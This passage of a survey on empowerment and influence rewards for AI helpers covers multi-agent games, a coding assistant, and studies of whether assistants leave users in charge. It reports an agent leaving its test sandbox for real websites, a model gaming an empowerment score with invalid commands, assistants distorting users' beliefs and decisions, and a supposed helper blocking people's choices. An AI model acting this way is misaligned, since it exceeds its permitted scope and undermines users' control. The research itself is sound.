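| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence with a learned model of others | 392 | 588 |

All three versions of the influence agents beat the ordinary learners in both games. They also beat agents that had the same ability to see others' actions or send messages but no influence reward, so those abilities alone don't explain the improvement. No single version beat the inequity-averse agents in both games, although those agents could see one another's rewards and the influence agents could not.

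Collective reward can be misleading in Harvest because it rises if one agent never learns to pick apples, which leaves one fewer agent stripping the trees. Jaques and colleagues left out runs where this happened. They also tried multiplying collective reward by a measure of equality, and the agents rewarded for influence still scored higher than the ordinary learners.

Recordings of the games show one way influence helped. In a Cleanup run with a single influencer, that agent moved only when going for an apple, while the others wandered about. A neighbour that couldn't see the apple could infer from the influencer's movement that there was one, and an agent cleaning the river could infer from the influencer's stillness that no apples had grown yet.

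This arrangement works because the neighbours gain from responding. They collect apples for themselves, so they have no reason to keep following a signal that doesn't lead to any. The evidence for this from the basic version of Cleanup is weaker than it looks, because the influenced agents in the best-performing setup also received the influence reward. That gave them a reason to respond even when it brought them no apples.

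The messages are a better test because they can't physically block anyone or knock anyone off course, and the listener's movements depend only on what it has learned about getting apples. Across 100 training setups, agents influenced more often by messages also earned more (a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest). In Cleanup, the best results came from training the messages on influence alone. The listeners were selective, and a speaker's influence exceeded its own average in fewer than 10% of time steps.

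Jaques and colleagues note that their agents met repeatedly, so a speaker that sent unreliable messages would have lost its influence. This check is absent when agents meet only once. The argument also depends on the listener continuing to learn whether the messages help, which is less certain when the listener is a person who has come to rely on a helper's advice.

### Nothing in the formula about benefit

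The influence formula contains only the probabilities of actions, not the other agent's reward or how many options that agent has. An agent that scattered its neighbours by aiming the fining beam at them could earn as much influence reward as one that led them to apples, if both changed their neighbours' behaviour by the same amount.

The paper acknowledges that an agent could gain influence without cooperating, and that cooperation may depend on the game and on how heavily influence is weighted. In Cleanup and Harvest, much of the useful information one agent can give another is where the apples are. A helper in a user's surroundings has many other ways to influence the user, including withholding something the user needs.

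An earlier project shows how little influence says about whether an agent is friendly. Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton (2016), in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, designed the game companion that Salge and Polani later discussed. It accompanies a player through a dungeon full of enemies, and each turn it chooses the action with the highest expected value of

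0.5 × E_player + 0.2 × E_companion + 0.3 × E_transfer

The first two terms are the player's empowerment and the companion's own. E_transfer measures the companion's potential influence on what the player later senses.

In a series of staged scenes, whenever the player's empowerment had any weight in the score, the companion shot an enemy that was about to kill the player. The companion's own empowerment was higher in the middle of a room than in a corridor, where it could only move forwards or back, so that term alone would have kept it from following the player out. It followed because of the influence term. It also avoided getting in the player's way without having learned to do so in advance. Standing right beside the player would have given it influence but blocked one of the player's moves, so the combined score favoured the diagonal squares.

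The companion looked only two moves ahead, so it didn't protect a player who could survive more than two hits. The designers fixed this by making injured characters less able to act, so that every injury reduced empowerment. The companion also treated the player's gun as a danger to itself and tended to stay out of range. The designers had it ignore any action by the player that would probably kill it, a correction they called trust.

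With these fixes, the companion would even sacrifice itself if the player was one hit from death. The designers found the weights by experiment, and no human players took part.

In *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean* (2018), Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius adapted this design to create an enemy. Their character also maximised its own empowerment and its influence over the player, but it minimised the player's empowerment. According to Jaques and colleagues, the influence term mostly kept the character close to the player. A friend and an enemy both need to be close enough to affect the player, so a positive weight on influence suits either one. They differ in the weight on the player's own empowerment, which is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy.

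### Paying the listener

An agent can also earn reward for letting others influence it. In *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication*, van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues (2020) used this approach to address a common problem in team training. Agents that learn together come to expect particular behaviour from their partners and stop reacting to what the partners actually do, so the team fails when one of them changes strategy.

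Their remedy is to add a form of *transfer empowerment* to the team's reward:

E_k→j = max over k's behaviour of I(A_k; A_j one step later)

The expression looks much like the influence reward, but here the reacting agent, j, learns to increase it. Agent j becomes more responsive to k, which gives k more influence over j. Salge and Polani wanted a robot to give its user this same kind of influence.

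Taking the maximum also makes a difference. In the earlier example, k earns influence reward only while it varies its actions. If k always stands still, the reward falls to zero, even though j would still go left if k moved. Transfer empowerment stays at 0.53 bits because it measures how j would respond. Van der Heiden and colleagues argue that this suits a team late in training, when the best behaviour may be quite predictable and a reward for actual influence could push agents away from it.

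For larger teams, they propose *joint empowerment*, the most information that the agents' combined actions could carry about the next state of the world. It takes one calculation for the whole team, whereas transfer empowerment takes one for each pair of agents.

In one task, three agents had to reach three different landmarks without colliding.

| Added reward | Successful runs | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
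| None (standard team training) | 80.5% | 53.3% |
| Social influence | 61.9% | 70.3% |
| Transfer empowerment | 89.9% | 43.3% |
| Joint empowerment | 95.9% | 13.3% |

Joint empowerment did best, but the agents' reactions to one another are probably not the only reason. Joint empowerment is low wherever the agents have little room to manoeuvre, so it also gives them a direct reason to keep apart. The researchers mention this when they explain the low collision rate.

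Another task tests responsiveness more directly. A speaker who can see the obstacles has to guide a listener who can't, using fewer symbols than there are possible destinations. With transfer empowerment, the listener reached its destination in 61.1% of runs, compared with 40.5% for standard team training and 31.5% for social influence. In an easier version with no obstacles and a symbol for every destination, transfer empowerment did about as well as standard training (91.1% against 92.0%).

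These agents trained and worked with the same partners throughout. The paper leaves cooperation with unfamiliar partners, including people, to future work, although responsiveness would matter most there.

High transfer empowerment also doesn't mean that the listener reacts well, as van der Heiden and colleagues point out. A listener that always does the opposite of what the speaker wants scores as high as one that complies. In their experiments, the team's shared reward favoured useful reactions, but a helper that doesn't know the user's goal has no such reward.

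A related project, *Social Navigation with Human Empowerment driven Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), comes closer to assistance. It trains a robot to reach a destination safely while giving weight to the empowerment of the people around it. The robot still has its own task, but other people's freedom of movement affects how it does that task.

### Rewards based on what others earn

Another group of rewards is based on other agents' payoffs, not on control or influence. These rewards are the closest to ordinary altruism, and they require the most information because an agent has to know what the others are earning.

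The simplest is *prosocial reward sharing*, in which an agent's reward is a weighted average of its own payoff and its partner's:

U_i = (1 − α) R_i + α R_j

At α = 0 the agent is selfish, at 0.5 it weighs its own and its partner's rewards equally, and at 1 it considers only its partner's. *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) studied this reward in the Stag Hunt, a game about trust. Two players each choose between hunting a stag and gathering mushrooms. Hunting together gives the highest reward, gathering is safe, and hunting alone is dangerous.

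Suppose hunting together gives each player a payoff of 2, gathering always gives 1, and hunting alone gives −3. A selfish player should hunt only if it thinks its partner is at least 80% likely to join. For a player with α = 0.5, the threshold drops to 40%, because gathering now risks leaving the partner to hunt alone and lose 3.

Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that one sufficiently prosocial player is enough to lead both players to the better outcome. The prosocial player hunts more readily, and its partner learns that hunting is worthwhile. This can fail in larger groups. For example, in a five-player game where the lowest effort by any player determines the result, even several prosocial players might not help. Peysakhovich and Lerer also warn against setting α close to 1, since a selfless agent may learn to do things that hurt itself more than they help its partner.

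Jaques and colleagues tried reward sharing in their own games, where each agent received its own reward plus 0.85 times everyone else's. The groups collected more apples but divided them very unevenly. In every Cleanup run that scored above 20 points, at least one agent earned zero or negative reward.

McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, found much the same problem with a reward that they took from social psychology. *Social value orientation* describes how a person would like to divide rewards between themselves and others. They express it as an angle:

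θ = arctan (average reward of the others / own reward)

U_i = r_i − w × | θ_target − θ |

A target of 0° means the agent gets everything, 45° means an equal split, and 90° means the others get everything. The weight w sets the size of the penalty for departing from the target. The angle depends only on the split, so a tiny harvest shared equally meets a 45° target as well as a large one. This may partly explain why groups with this target collected almost nothing in Cleanup.

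Groups of only altruists, with a target of 90°, did far better, but a few members ended up with most of the apples, because someone had to eat them even when everyone wanted the others to. Mixed groups with an average target of 75° avoided this. In Cleanup they collected 1,938.5 points against 563.8 for the pure altruists, and they scored 0.87 for equality against 0.41, where 1 is a perfectly equal split. In a version of Harvest, the pure altruists collected more (1,552.7 against 1,167.9) but shared it much less equally (0.29 against 0.76).

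A helper with a single user would avoid this particular problem, because the user is happy to receive the benefit. The result matters more when many helpers serve one another or share a group of users.

*Inequity aversion*, the reward behind the middle scores in the apple table, subtracts a penalty for unequal earnings. Hughes and colleagues adapted it from an economic model of fairness. For a group of N agents,

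U_i = r_i − [α / (N − 1)] Σ max(r_j − r_i, 0) − [β / (N − 1)] Σ max(r_i − r_j, 0)

where both sums run over the other agents. The α term is a crude model of envy, since it penalises an agent for earning less than others. The β term penalises it for earning more, which is closer to guilt. Agents rarely pick apples at the same moment, so the researchers compared running totals that gave more weight to recent rewards, and every agent could see everyone's total.

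Guilt worked well in Cleanup. In groups of five guilty agents, two took on most of the cleaning, which was the quickest way to let the others catch up. But nearly all the agents had to feel guilt, because selfish agents could take advantage of the guilty ones.

Envy worked better in Harvest, where one envious agent in five was enough. At the strongest reported setting (α = 5), an envious agent loses 12.5 points when a single rival is ten apples ahead, but only one point when it fires the beam. It therefore used the beam to fine agents that took too many apples, and the orchard survived. The fines used up much of the group's reward.

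Envy can also make an agent do harm for no gain. In a two-player test, one player started with twice as many apples as the other, who could press a button that removed them. Selfish agents never pressed it because they gained nothing, but envious agents did. A reward can therefore depend on what others earn and still lead an agent to take it away from them.

The larger difficulty for a helper is that people, unlike games, don't come with a score. To use any of these rewards, a helper would first have to estimate how well the user is doing by the user's own standards, which brings back the problem of goal inference. The influence reward requires only a prediction of what others will do, and Franzmeyer and colleagues' choice scores also don't require knowing what anyone wants. These two need less information, but they don't measure whether the user is better off.

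### The same measure with a different beneficiary

In the comparisons so far, the rewards, games and learning methods all differ. Shah and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison because their agents all use the same empowerment formula and differ only in whose empowerment they raise.

In the linked-pendulum experiment, each agent's empowerment measures its control over its own angle 1.3 seconds ahead. When both agents pursued their own empowerment and one was much stronger, the stronger one swung upright and stayed there, and the cord between them held the weaker one down. Neither agent was trying to dominate the other, but the stronger one's objective did not include the weaker one's loss.

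Agents of similar strength could both get upright, but each then usually had less empowerment than a dominant agent would have. A strong agent therefore had little reason to prefer that outcome.

When one agent instead worked to increase the other's empowerment, it used its strength to help the weaker agent rather than hold it down. The stronger the helper was, the less strength the other agent needed.

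The flock simulations show the same contrast in a large group. In an ordinary flock, the birds line up with their neighbours, and their average empowerment falls as each loses control over its own direction. When each of 125 birds pursued its own empowerment, the flock split into two streams flying in opposite directions, and average empowerment stayed much higher.

The 99 birds that served a single leader gave up that control. Working to empower someone else is therefore quite different from working to empower everyone, and a group of perfectly devoted helpers can leave most of its members with less control than a selfish group would.

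The table compares the rewards. "Whose actions" means the actions whose effects the reward measures. The payoff-based rewards don't measure the effects of any particular agent's actions.

| Reward | Whose actions | Whose outcomes | What the agent must know | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social influence | Its own | Other agents' next actions | How others would respond to each of its actions | Changes what others do without helping them |
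| Transfer empowerment (paid to the listener) | The other agent's | The listener's next action | How it would respond to each of the other's actions | Responds reliably but not usefully |
| Coupled empowerment | Its own and the player's | What it and the player later sense | Everyone's possible moves and the rules of the game | Misses distant dangers or treats the player as a threat |
| Another agent's empowerment | The other agent's | The other agent's future states | The other agent's possible actions and where they lead | Sacrifices the control of anyone it doesn't serve |
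| Prosocial reward sharing | None in particular | Its own payoff and its partners' | Its partners' rewards | Some agents end up with nothing |
| Social value orientation | None in particular | The split between itself and the group | The others' average reward | In all-altruist groups, a few agents receive most of the reward |
| Inequity aversion | None in particular | The gaps between its earnings and others' | Every agent's recent rewards | Envious agents destroy rewards, and selfish agents exploit guilty ones |

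## What has been found with language models and real users?

Most of the helpers so far worked in grids and simple games, where a program can list every move a user might make. A programmer has far too many options to list. A familiar problem with coding assistants is that the programmer accepts a long block of suggested code, then has to find and fix the one part based on a wrong guess about what they wanted.

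Ellis, Myers and colleagues address this fault in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* with a method called Empower. The helper writes the predictable parts of a program and stops where the programmer has a real choice.

### Stopping where the writer has a choice

A language model handles text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every token that might come next. Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of a whole stretch of text. Empower cuts a finished program at a random point and finds the longest continuation, i tokens long, for which

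−log₂ P(next i tokens | program so far) < η

The designer chooses the threshold η. In the main experiments it was 0.32, so the model had to give the whole stretch a probability above about 80%.

Suppose the finished program contains these lines, and the cut falls just after `range(`:

```python
scores = [int(s) for s in input().split()]
for i in range(len(scores)):
    if scores[i] > limit:
```

With some invented probabilities, the calculation might go like this:

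| Next piece | Its probability | Probability of the stretch so far | −log₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| `len` | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.04 |
| `(scores` | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.10 |
| `)):` and a new line | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| `if` | 0.35 | 0.32 | 1.66 |

The value in the last row exceeds 0.32, so the helper learns to suggest `len(scores)):` and stop there. The code inside the loop depends on what the program is for. Ellis and colleagues did not give the problem statement to the model that supplies the probabilities, so its predictions are uncertain for choices that depend on the problem.

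The rest is ordinary *fine-tuning*, which means training an existing language model further on chosen examples. The helper is trained to reproduce the selected stretches. Nobody has to rate its suggestions, and the training uses no reward.

The connection with effective empowerment is that predictable actions carry little information. If almost any programmer would type `len(scores)):` at this point, watching someone type it reveals almost nothing about where the program is going. Call the person's next token A and the later text S. Given the program so far,

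I(A; S) = H(A) − H(A | S) ≤ H(A)

Effective empowerment therefore can't exceed the uncertainty about the next token. Ellis and colleagues use a language model in place of the person and estimate that uncertainty from a single sample, the text that actually came next.

This is far from empowerment in the full sense. The rule leaves out what else the person could have written, and it doesn't compare what they could achieve with and without a suggestion. It also treats all unpredictable tokens alike. The later text contains the token itself, so H(A | S) is zero, and an unusual variable name can count as much as the choice of an algorithm. Empower measures how confidently a language model can predict the next stretch of text. A designer who had never heard of empowerment might have adopted the same rule to stop an assistant from guessing, so good results would show that the rule is useful but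 would be weaker evidence for the theory behind it.

### Simulated programmers and 18 real ones

The training data came from 4,138 competitive programming problems, each with one attempted solution written by a language model instead of a human. For the tests, a larger language model played the programmer on 554 problems from LiveCodeBench, a regularly updated collection. At each turn, the helper made a suggestion, which the simulated programmer accepted or rejected before adding up to ten tokens of its own.

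The table shows the percentage of problems for which the finished program passed every test.

| Simulated programmer | Helper | Empower | Fine-tuned on the next 20 tokens | Untrained | Untrained, 10 tokens at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Llama 8B | 28.2 | 9.7 | 17.0 | 15.6 |
| Llama 70B | Qwen 8B | 21.8 | 16.7 | 18.3 | 19.8 |
| Llama 70B | Qwen 14B | 24.9 | 14.5 | 16.1 | 17.4 |
| Gemma 27B | Llama 8B | 17.6 | 7.0 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
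| Gemma 27B | Qwen 8B | 17.8 | 8.6 | 9.2 | 9.0 |
| Gemma 27B | Qwen 14B | 17.0 | 8.8 | 8.6 | 6.2 |

Empower came first in all six rows of the results table. Ellis and colleagues report an average gain of 192% over a fine-tuned baseline, but that figure matches only the top row, where Empower's pass rate was 28.2% and the baseline's was 9.7%. The average gain across all six rows is about 107%, and the gain in the second row is 31%.

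The baseline is also weak. With Llama 70B as the programmer, fine-tuning on a fixed 20 tokens made every helper worse than not fine-tuning it. Empower leads the best alternative in the second row by two percentage points, which is within the margin of error. Neither set of results includes a simulated programmer working alone, so we can't tell how much any of these helpers improved on no help.

The top row also shows why acceptance is a poor measure of help. The simulated programmer accepted 53.7% of the untrained helper's short suggestions and only 31.7% of Empower's, yet it solved nearly twice as many problems with Empower. A short suggestion is easy to accept even if it contributes very little. Ellis and colleagues therefore added a score that accounts for effort, in which a correct program is worth

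0.999^(0.1 × tokens read + 0.5 × tokens written)

and an incorrect one is worth nothing. Someone who reads 1,000 tokens of suggestions and writes 200 tokens on the way to a correct program scores about 0.82. Empower also did best on this measure in every row.

Then 18 people tried the method on one of two Python problems. Each person spent 25 minutes on the problem alone and 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order. One assistant was Empower, and the other was the same model without fine-tuning, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew which was which.

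| | Empower | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| People who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Average length of a suggestion | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Fourteen of the 18 people preferred Empower, a statistically significant result. Their acceptance rate was also significantly higher with Empower, by 31% in relative terms. Because Empower made 38% fewer suggestions, people still accepted fewer in total, roughly 17 each compared with 21. They seem to have liked an assistant that interrupted less and left them less to clean up.

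This study used a threshold of 4 instead of 0.32 because people in a pilot preferred it. With this threshold, the helper can continue until the probability of the whole stretch falls to about 6%, so it would have carried on past the `if` in the example above. The version people preferred therefore guesses far more than the one in the table of pass rates. The comparison with an untrained model also can't separate the effect of the stopping rule from the effects of fine-tuning in general. The reported results cover preferences, acceptance and deletions, but not whether people got further with the problem or felt more in control of it.

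### Measuring the agent's own power

Other researchers have used effective empowerment to evaluate language models rather than train them. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) asked whether an agent's control over its surroundings predicts how well it does at tasks. If it does, an evaluator could judge an agent from a record of its behaviour, without writing and marking a test for every possible goal.

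Their method, EELMA, uses ESR's contrastive learning to estimate how much an agent's actions reveal about what comes later. Text can describe the same state in different words, such as "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2", so EELMA first converts each description into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. Descriptions of the same state then get nearly the same numbers. In two puzzles small enough for an exact calculation, the estimates closely followed the true values, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.94.

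In the harder test, Song and colleagues compared four models on WebArena, a set of working copies of websites where agents carry out everyday tasks. In three of the four types of site, agents with higher estimated empowerment also earned more reward (correlations of 0.83 to 0.94). On the shopping site the two were unrelated, perhaps because the hard part was reasoning about prices rather than finding the right page. With all the sites pooled, the correlation was 0.39.

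The exceptions show that the score does not measure whether a model's actions are useful. One model, Qwen, scored high on the Reddit tasks but did badly at them. In 40% of its attempts it had left the test copy for real websites, where it had many new places to go but no way to finish the task. In a simulated customer-service department for a retailer, the smallest model scored highest. It invented invalid commands that each produced a different error message, so its actions determined what happened next without helping any customer.

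All of this concerns the agent's power. The score rises when an agent enters a valid administrator password, so it could help with monitoring, but a high score for a helper doesn't mean its user has any power. To estimate a user's power in the same way, researchers would need to see what the user did next, which a chat log rarely shows. Studies of ordinary assistants have therefore measured other things.

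### Whether ordinary assistants leave people in charge

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the assistant developed by Anthropic, where two of the four authors work. They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that

- their beliefs about reality are inaccurate,
- their value judgments are not authentically their own, or
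- their actions don't fit their values.

This definition depends little on how many options a person has. A prisoner who understands the situation and acts on their own values is empowered in this sense, though their empowerment measured in bits would be low. Losing a skill doesn't count as disempowerment unless the person needs it to see the world accurately or act on their values. Sharma and colleagues give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars because they have GPS.

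The researchers could seldom tell from a transcript what someone truly values, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. For example, a user might ask Claude whether their partner is manipulative. If Claude says yes without question, the answer might distort the user's beliefs. If Claude writes a confrontational message and the user sends it unchanged, the user may have done something they wouldn't have done on their own.

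The conversations came from one week in December 2025. One language model removed those where the issue hardly arises, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe". More than 95% of its ratings on a validation set were within one level of a human's rating. Anthropic published the rates for severe potential in a summary of the research:

| Type | Severe cases |
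|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 1 in 1,300 conversations |
| Distorted value judgments | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | 1 in 6,000 |

Mild cases were much more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 for each type. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software. A low overall rate can therefore greatly understate the rate among people who ask for personal advice.

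Signs that people had acted on what they were told appeared in 0.048% of conversations for distorted beliefs and 0.018% for distorted actions. Some users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, and then wrote things like "it wasn't me". These figures are probably underestimates, since someone who regrets taking advice may never return to the conversation to say so.

Claude rarely pushed people into any of this. People usually asked it what to do or whether they were in the right, and accepted the answer with little argument. This makes the problem difficult for a helper whose job is to do what the user asks.

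In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested AI assistants on six behaviours that might support human agency, which they define as a person's capacity to shape their future deliberately through action. A language model wrote 500 messages from imaginary users for each behaviour. Another model marked the replies, starting at 10 points and deducting some for each fault. For example, an assistant lost seven points for giving a full answer to a student who had asked only for guidance. The averages for the 25 models tested were low.

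| Behaviour | What the imaginary user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out crucial information | 24.2% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes a close personal or professional relationship | 33.0% |
| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | 33.5% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the assistant to make a major life decision | 39.2% |
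| Correct misinformation | Includes a false statement in a long paragraph | 39.6% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Cares more about something odd, such as palindromes, than about money | 42.1% |

No developer's models did well at everything. Anthropic's had the highest scores overall and were the most likely to leave important decisions to the user (59.5%). They were also the most likely to steer people away from unusual values, scoring only 25.1% for respecting them. xAI's models scored 52.0% for respecting unusual values but only 17.8% for leaving important decisions to the user.

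One reason is that the behaviours require different responses to what the user wants. An assistant has to go along with the user to respect an unusual value, but it has to refuse in order to leave a decision with someone who is begging it to decide. A critic could reasonably object that refusing also overrides the user. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that people will disagree about what counts as agency, and advise developers not to train models to raise these scores.

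They also asked 468 people to mark some of the replies. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the typical person's agreement with the average of the others was only 0.32. The marking model's agreement with the human average was higher, at 0.58.

All 25 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores don't describe current assistants. Newer models did better on some behaviours and worse on others. Most of the older models almost never asked a clarifying question, while the latest ones tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, scored between 62% and 81%. But on social boundaries, Claude 3.5 models scored around 90% and Claude 4 models between 12% and 24%. Better general ability evidently doesn't produce these behaviours by itself, and a developer's newer models can lose one that earlier versions had.

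### What people approve of

Developers have often trained assistants on people's judgments of which replies are better. This training helps users keep control only if people prefer replies that preserve that control, and Sharma and colleagues found signs that they often don't.

One study examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a larger share of thumbs up than the average conversation, whether the potential concerned beliefs, values or actions. Ratings fell below average when there were signs that people had acted on a distorted value judgment or sent words that weren't their own, but stayed above average when people had adopted a false belief, presumably because they still believed it.

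People who rate conversations are not typical users, and each rating covers a whole conversation. Nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful reply. Still, if users noticed these patterns at the time and disliked them, the ratings should have been lower.

A separate experiment tested whether this preference carries over into training. Developers train an assistant to score well on a *preference model*, which learns to predict which of several replies people would favour. Sharma and colleagues prepared 360 artificial conversations in which a user invites a disempowering reply, for example by asking the assistant to settle a moral question for them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each, and the preference model selected the reply it scored highest from a random group of N of them. In this method, called best-of-N selection, a larger N means stronger pressure towards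 whatever the preference model rewards.

The share of disempowering replies changed little as N grew. It should have risen if the preference model shared the tastes of the people who clicked thumbs up, and fallen if the model protected users. The model had learned to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, but this made almost no difference to whether the chosen reply left the decision with the user. The result is only a rough guide, because the model that classified the replies was inconsistent and the conversations were deliberately extreme. But it suggests that training for general helpfulness won't fix the problem without a separate measure of the user's power.

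Feeling capable isn't a sufficient measure either. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), a study by researchers at Google and the research firm Gemic, followed 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore. The users consistently linked their continued use to feeling more able to do things, and this feeling often outweighed their doubts about accuracy. They may well have been right, since an assistant lets people do things they otherwise couldn't, but their impressions don't show what they could still do without it.

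*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised trials, with 1,222 people, that tested that directly. In the second and better controlled of the two trials on fractions, people first solved three easy problems alone. Half then worked through 11 more with GPT-5 in a sidebar, where they could simply ask for the answer, while the other half worked without it. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone the same three final problems.

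People with the AI did better while they had it, but afterwards they solved 71% of the final problems, compared with 77% for people who had worked alone. The first trial found a larger gap (57% against 74%), but its exclusion rules may have left weaker participants in the AI group. The third trial found a similar pattern in reading comprehension.

How people used the AI seems to matter. In the second trial, 61% of those with access said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, about the same as people with no AI. Liu and colleagues didn't assign people to these groups, so the difference might reflect the kind of person who asks for answers, although all the groups had done about equally well at the start.

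The sessions lasted about 15 minutes, and nobody was paid more for correct answers, so the trials can't show whether the loss lasts. They do show that each way of measuring power can miss the loss. By Sharma and colleagues' definition, getting worse at fractions is not disempowering in itself. A calculation of empowerment would show the loss only if it removed the AI. If it assumed the AI would always be there, it would show a gain, because the person can reach more correct answers.

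Some reliance on AI is clearly worthwhile, but it is hard to decide when it has gone too far. Research on AI advice usually treats reliance as excessive when someone accepts a wrong answer. That test doesn't work for emotional support, which has no answer to check. For AI companions, *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) instead looks for signs that reliance has become compulsive, crowded out other sources of support, or reduced the person's autonomy. In *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, Oberman (2026) proved that, under the assumptions of a simple model, relying more on advice never improves the outcome a person can guarantee for themselves and may worsen it.

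A helper like Empower might avoid some of the loss that Liu and colleagues found, because the user still makes the hard choices and so keeps practising. It might also take away the routine work that beginners learn from. The study with 18 programmers can't show whether either happens, because the session without an assistant came first.

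## Does more control over the world mean more ability to reach one's goals?

Increasing a person's empowerment helps them only if more control tends to come with more success in reaching their goals. Every method described so far relies on this link. A helper that doesn't know which door someone wants will open as many as it can, assuming this will make them more likely to get where they are going.

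### The argument from unknown goals

Jacob Cannell's online essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022) makes the boldest case for this assumption. Like Franzmeyer and colleagues, Cannell starts from instrumental convergence, the idea that people who want very different things all do better with more money, health, knowledge and time. Cannell concludes that a safe AI only has to empower people and doesn't need a detailed model of anyone's values.

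Replying to a reader, Cannell put the argument in symbols. Suppose a person values a possible future at

Σ βᵗ V(wₜ)

where wₜ is the state of the world at time t, V is the value the person puts on it, and β, a number between 0 and 1, sets how quickly they lose interest in later times. The helper doesn't know V, so it plans with a measure of the person's power instead. According to Cannell, the two plans become the same as β approaches 1, for a wide range of values the person might have. Someone who cares about the distant future almost as much as about today should first spend a long time getting into a strong position, and the early steps look much the same for everyone.

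A lot depends on how close the person's β is to 1. At 0.99 per year, half of the total weight falls within the first 69 years. At 0.9, half falls within the first seven, so a helper that spends those years building up the person's position will miss much of what they cared about.

Cannell's other reason is that people's values change in ways nobody can predict. If a helper commits to its best estimate of what someone values today, its error grows as that person changes, and it may lock in something they would later reject. Power remains useful whatever they come to want. This seems the stronger of the two arguments, since it depends on people being unpredictable but not on their being unusually patient.

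### Options have to be spent

Charlie Steiner, commenting on the essay, objected that an AI whose only goal is for people to be powerful ignores what they want the power for. Using power often means giving some of it up, so the AI has a reason to stop them from using it.

For example, if savings grow by 5% a year, they will always buy more next year than this year, so a helper with no end date would advise saving forever. An end date helps, but Stephen Zhao, another commenter, pointed out that choosing one is hard. A date that is too early makes the helper short-sighted, while one that is too late makes it hoard. A fixed date also causes odd behaviour as it approaches.

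Cannell largely accepted this, which is why the title includes "almost". On this view, empowerment is a proxy only for the long-term part of what people value, and the helper learns the short-term part, such as the wish for an expensive meal, in more ordinary ways. Cannell expects that to be the easy part. But most of what people now ask of AI helpers is short-term, so helpers would still have to infer people's goals for nearly all requests.

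People also give up options on purpose. Zhao's examples were tourists who take a submarine deep into the ocean and protesters who volunteer to be tied to a tree. *Reaction to "Empowerment is (almost) All We Need"* (2023) adds people who want to withdraw to the mountains. Cannell answered that the submarine tourists trade money for another kind of power, because they gain a good story to tell. Almost any choice can be explained this way, but then the objective no longer rules anything out. Also, no existing helper uses a formula that counts a good story as power.

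Zhao's best evidence was the *Lunar Lander* copilot that hovered when Du and colleagues gave empowerment too much weight. Zhao concluded that human empowerment "is not a safe target for optimization". Cannell attributed the hovering to the game's short length. If the craft had limited fuel and the pilot had years of work to do after landing, landing would keep options that hovering would lose.

A longer horizon fixed the blocked corridor in Franzmeyer and colleagues' grid, which gives this reply some support. But some choices permanently reduce an agent's options.

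A commenter called JenniferRM described the extreme case of someone who lives well for 500 years and then decides to die. A helper that maximised this person's empowerment would never agree, because death would leave them with none. Cannell replied that a well-aligned AI should prevent suicide anyway, since the wish to die usually comes from suffering that the AI could relieve. Another reader pointed out that several countries allow euthanasia. JenniferRM's broader objection, which applies equally to the hermit and the protester, was that people who have to negotiate with an AI over choices they might validly make still need some way to overrule it.

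Steiner also feared that the helper would turn the person into someone who wants only power, since such a person is easier to empower than one who keeps using it up on other things. Cannell saw no incentive for the AI to do this, arguing that an AI serving a person's long-term power is in effect serving whatever long-term goals they have.

Steven Byrnes raises a more basic difficulty in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*. People's goals are unsettled and open to influence, and nobody has found a precise way to separate good advice from manipulation. Even true information can change what someone wants. Measuring empowerment in bits doesn't solve this problem. If a helper talked someone into caring only about paperclips, that person could still take the same actions with the same results, so their empowerment score would not change.

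### Control that serves no goal

One of Cannell's readers imagined a person in front of a box that encrypts their actions and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. Every action leads to a different universe, so the person has very high empowerment but cannot bring about anything they want. Cannell had noticed a related flaw. Some sequence of keystrokes would give you control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, so that money counts as within your reach when empowerment is measured, even though you could never work out what to type.

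In November 2026, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues proved that failures like these can occur even in very simple worlds. In one example, a person stands in a hall with four rooms and wants to be in one of them. The hall also has a board of seven switches that turn on and off but affect nothing else. The person has three moves and can use each to head for a room, flip a switch or wait. The helper can either make the switches work, which blocks the rooms, or open the rooms, which freezes the switches.

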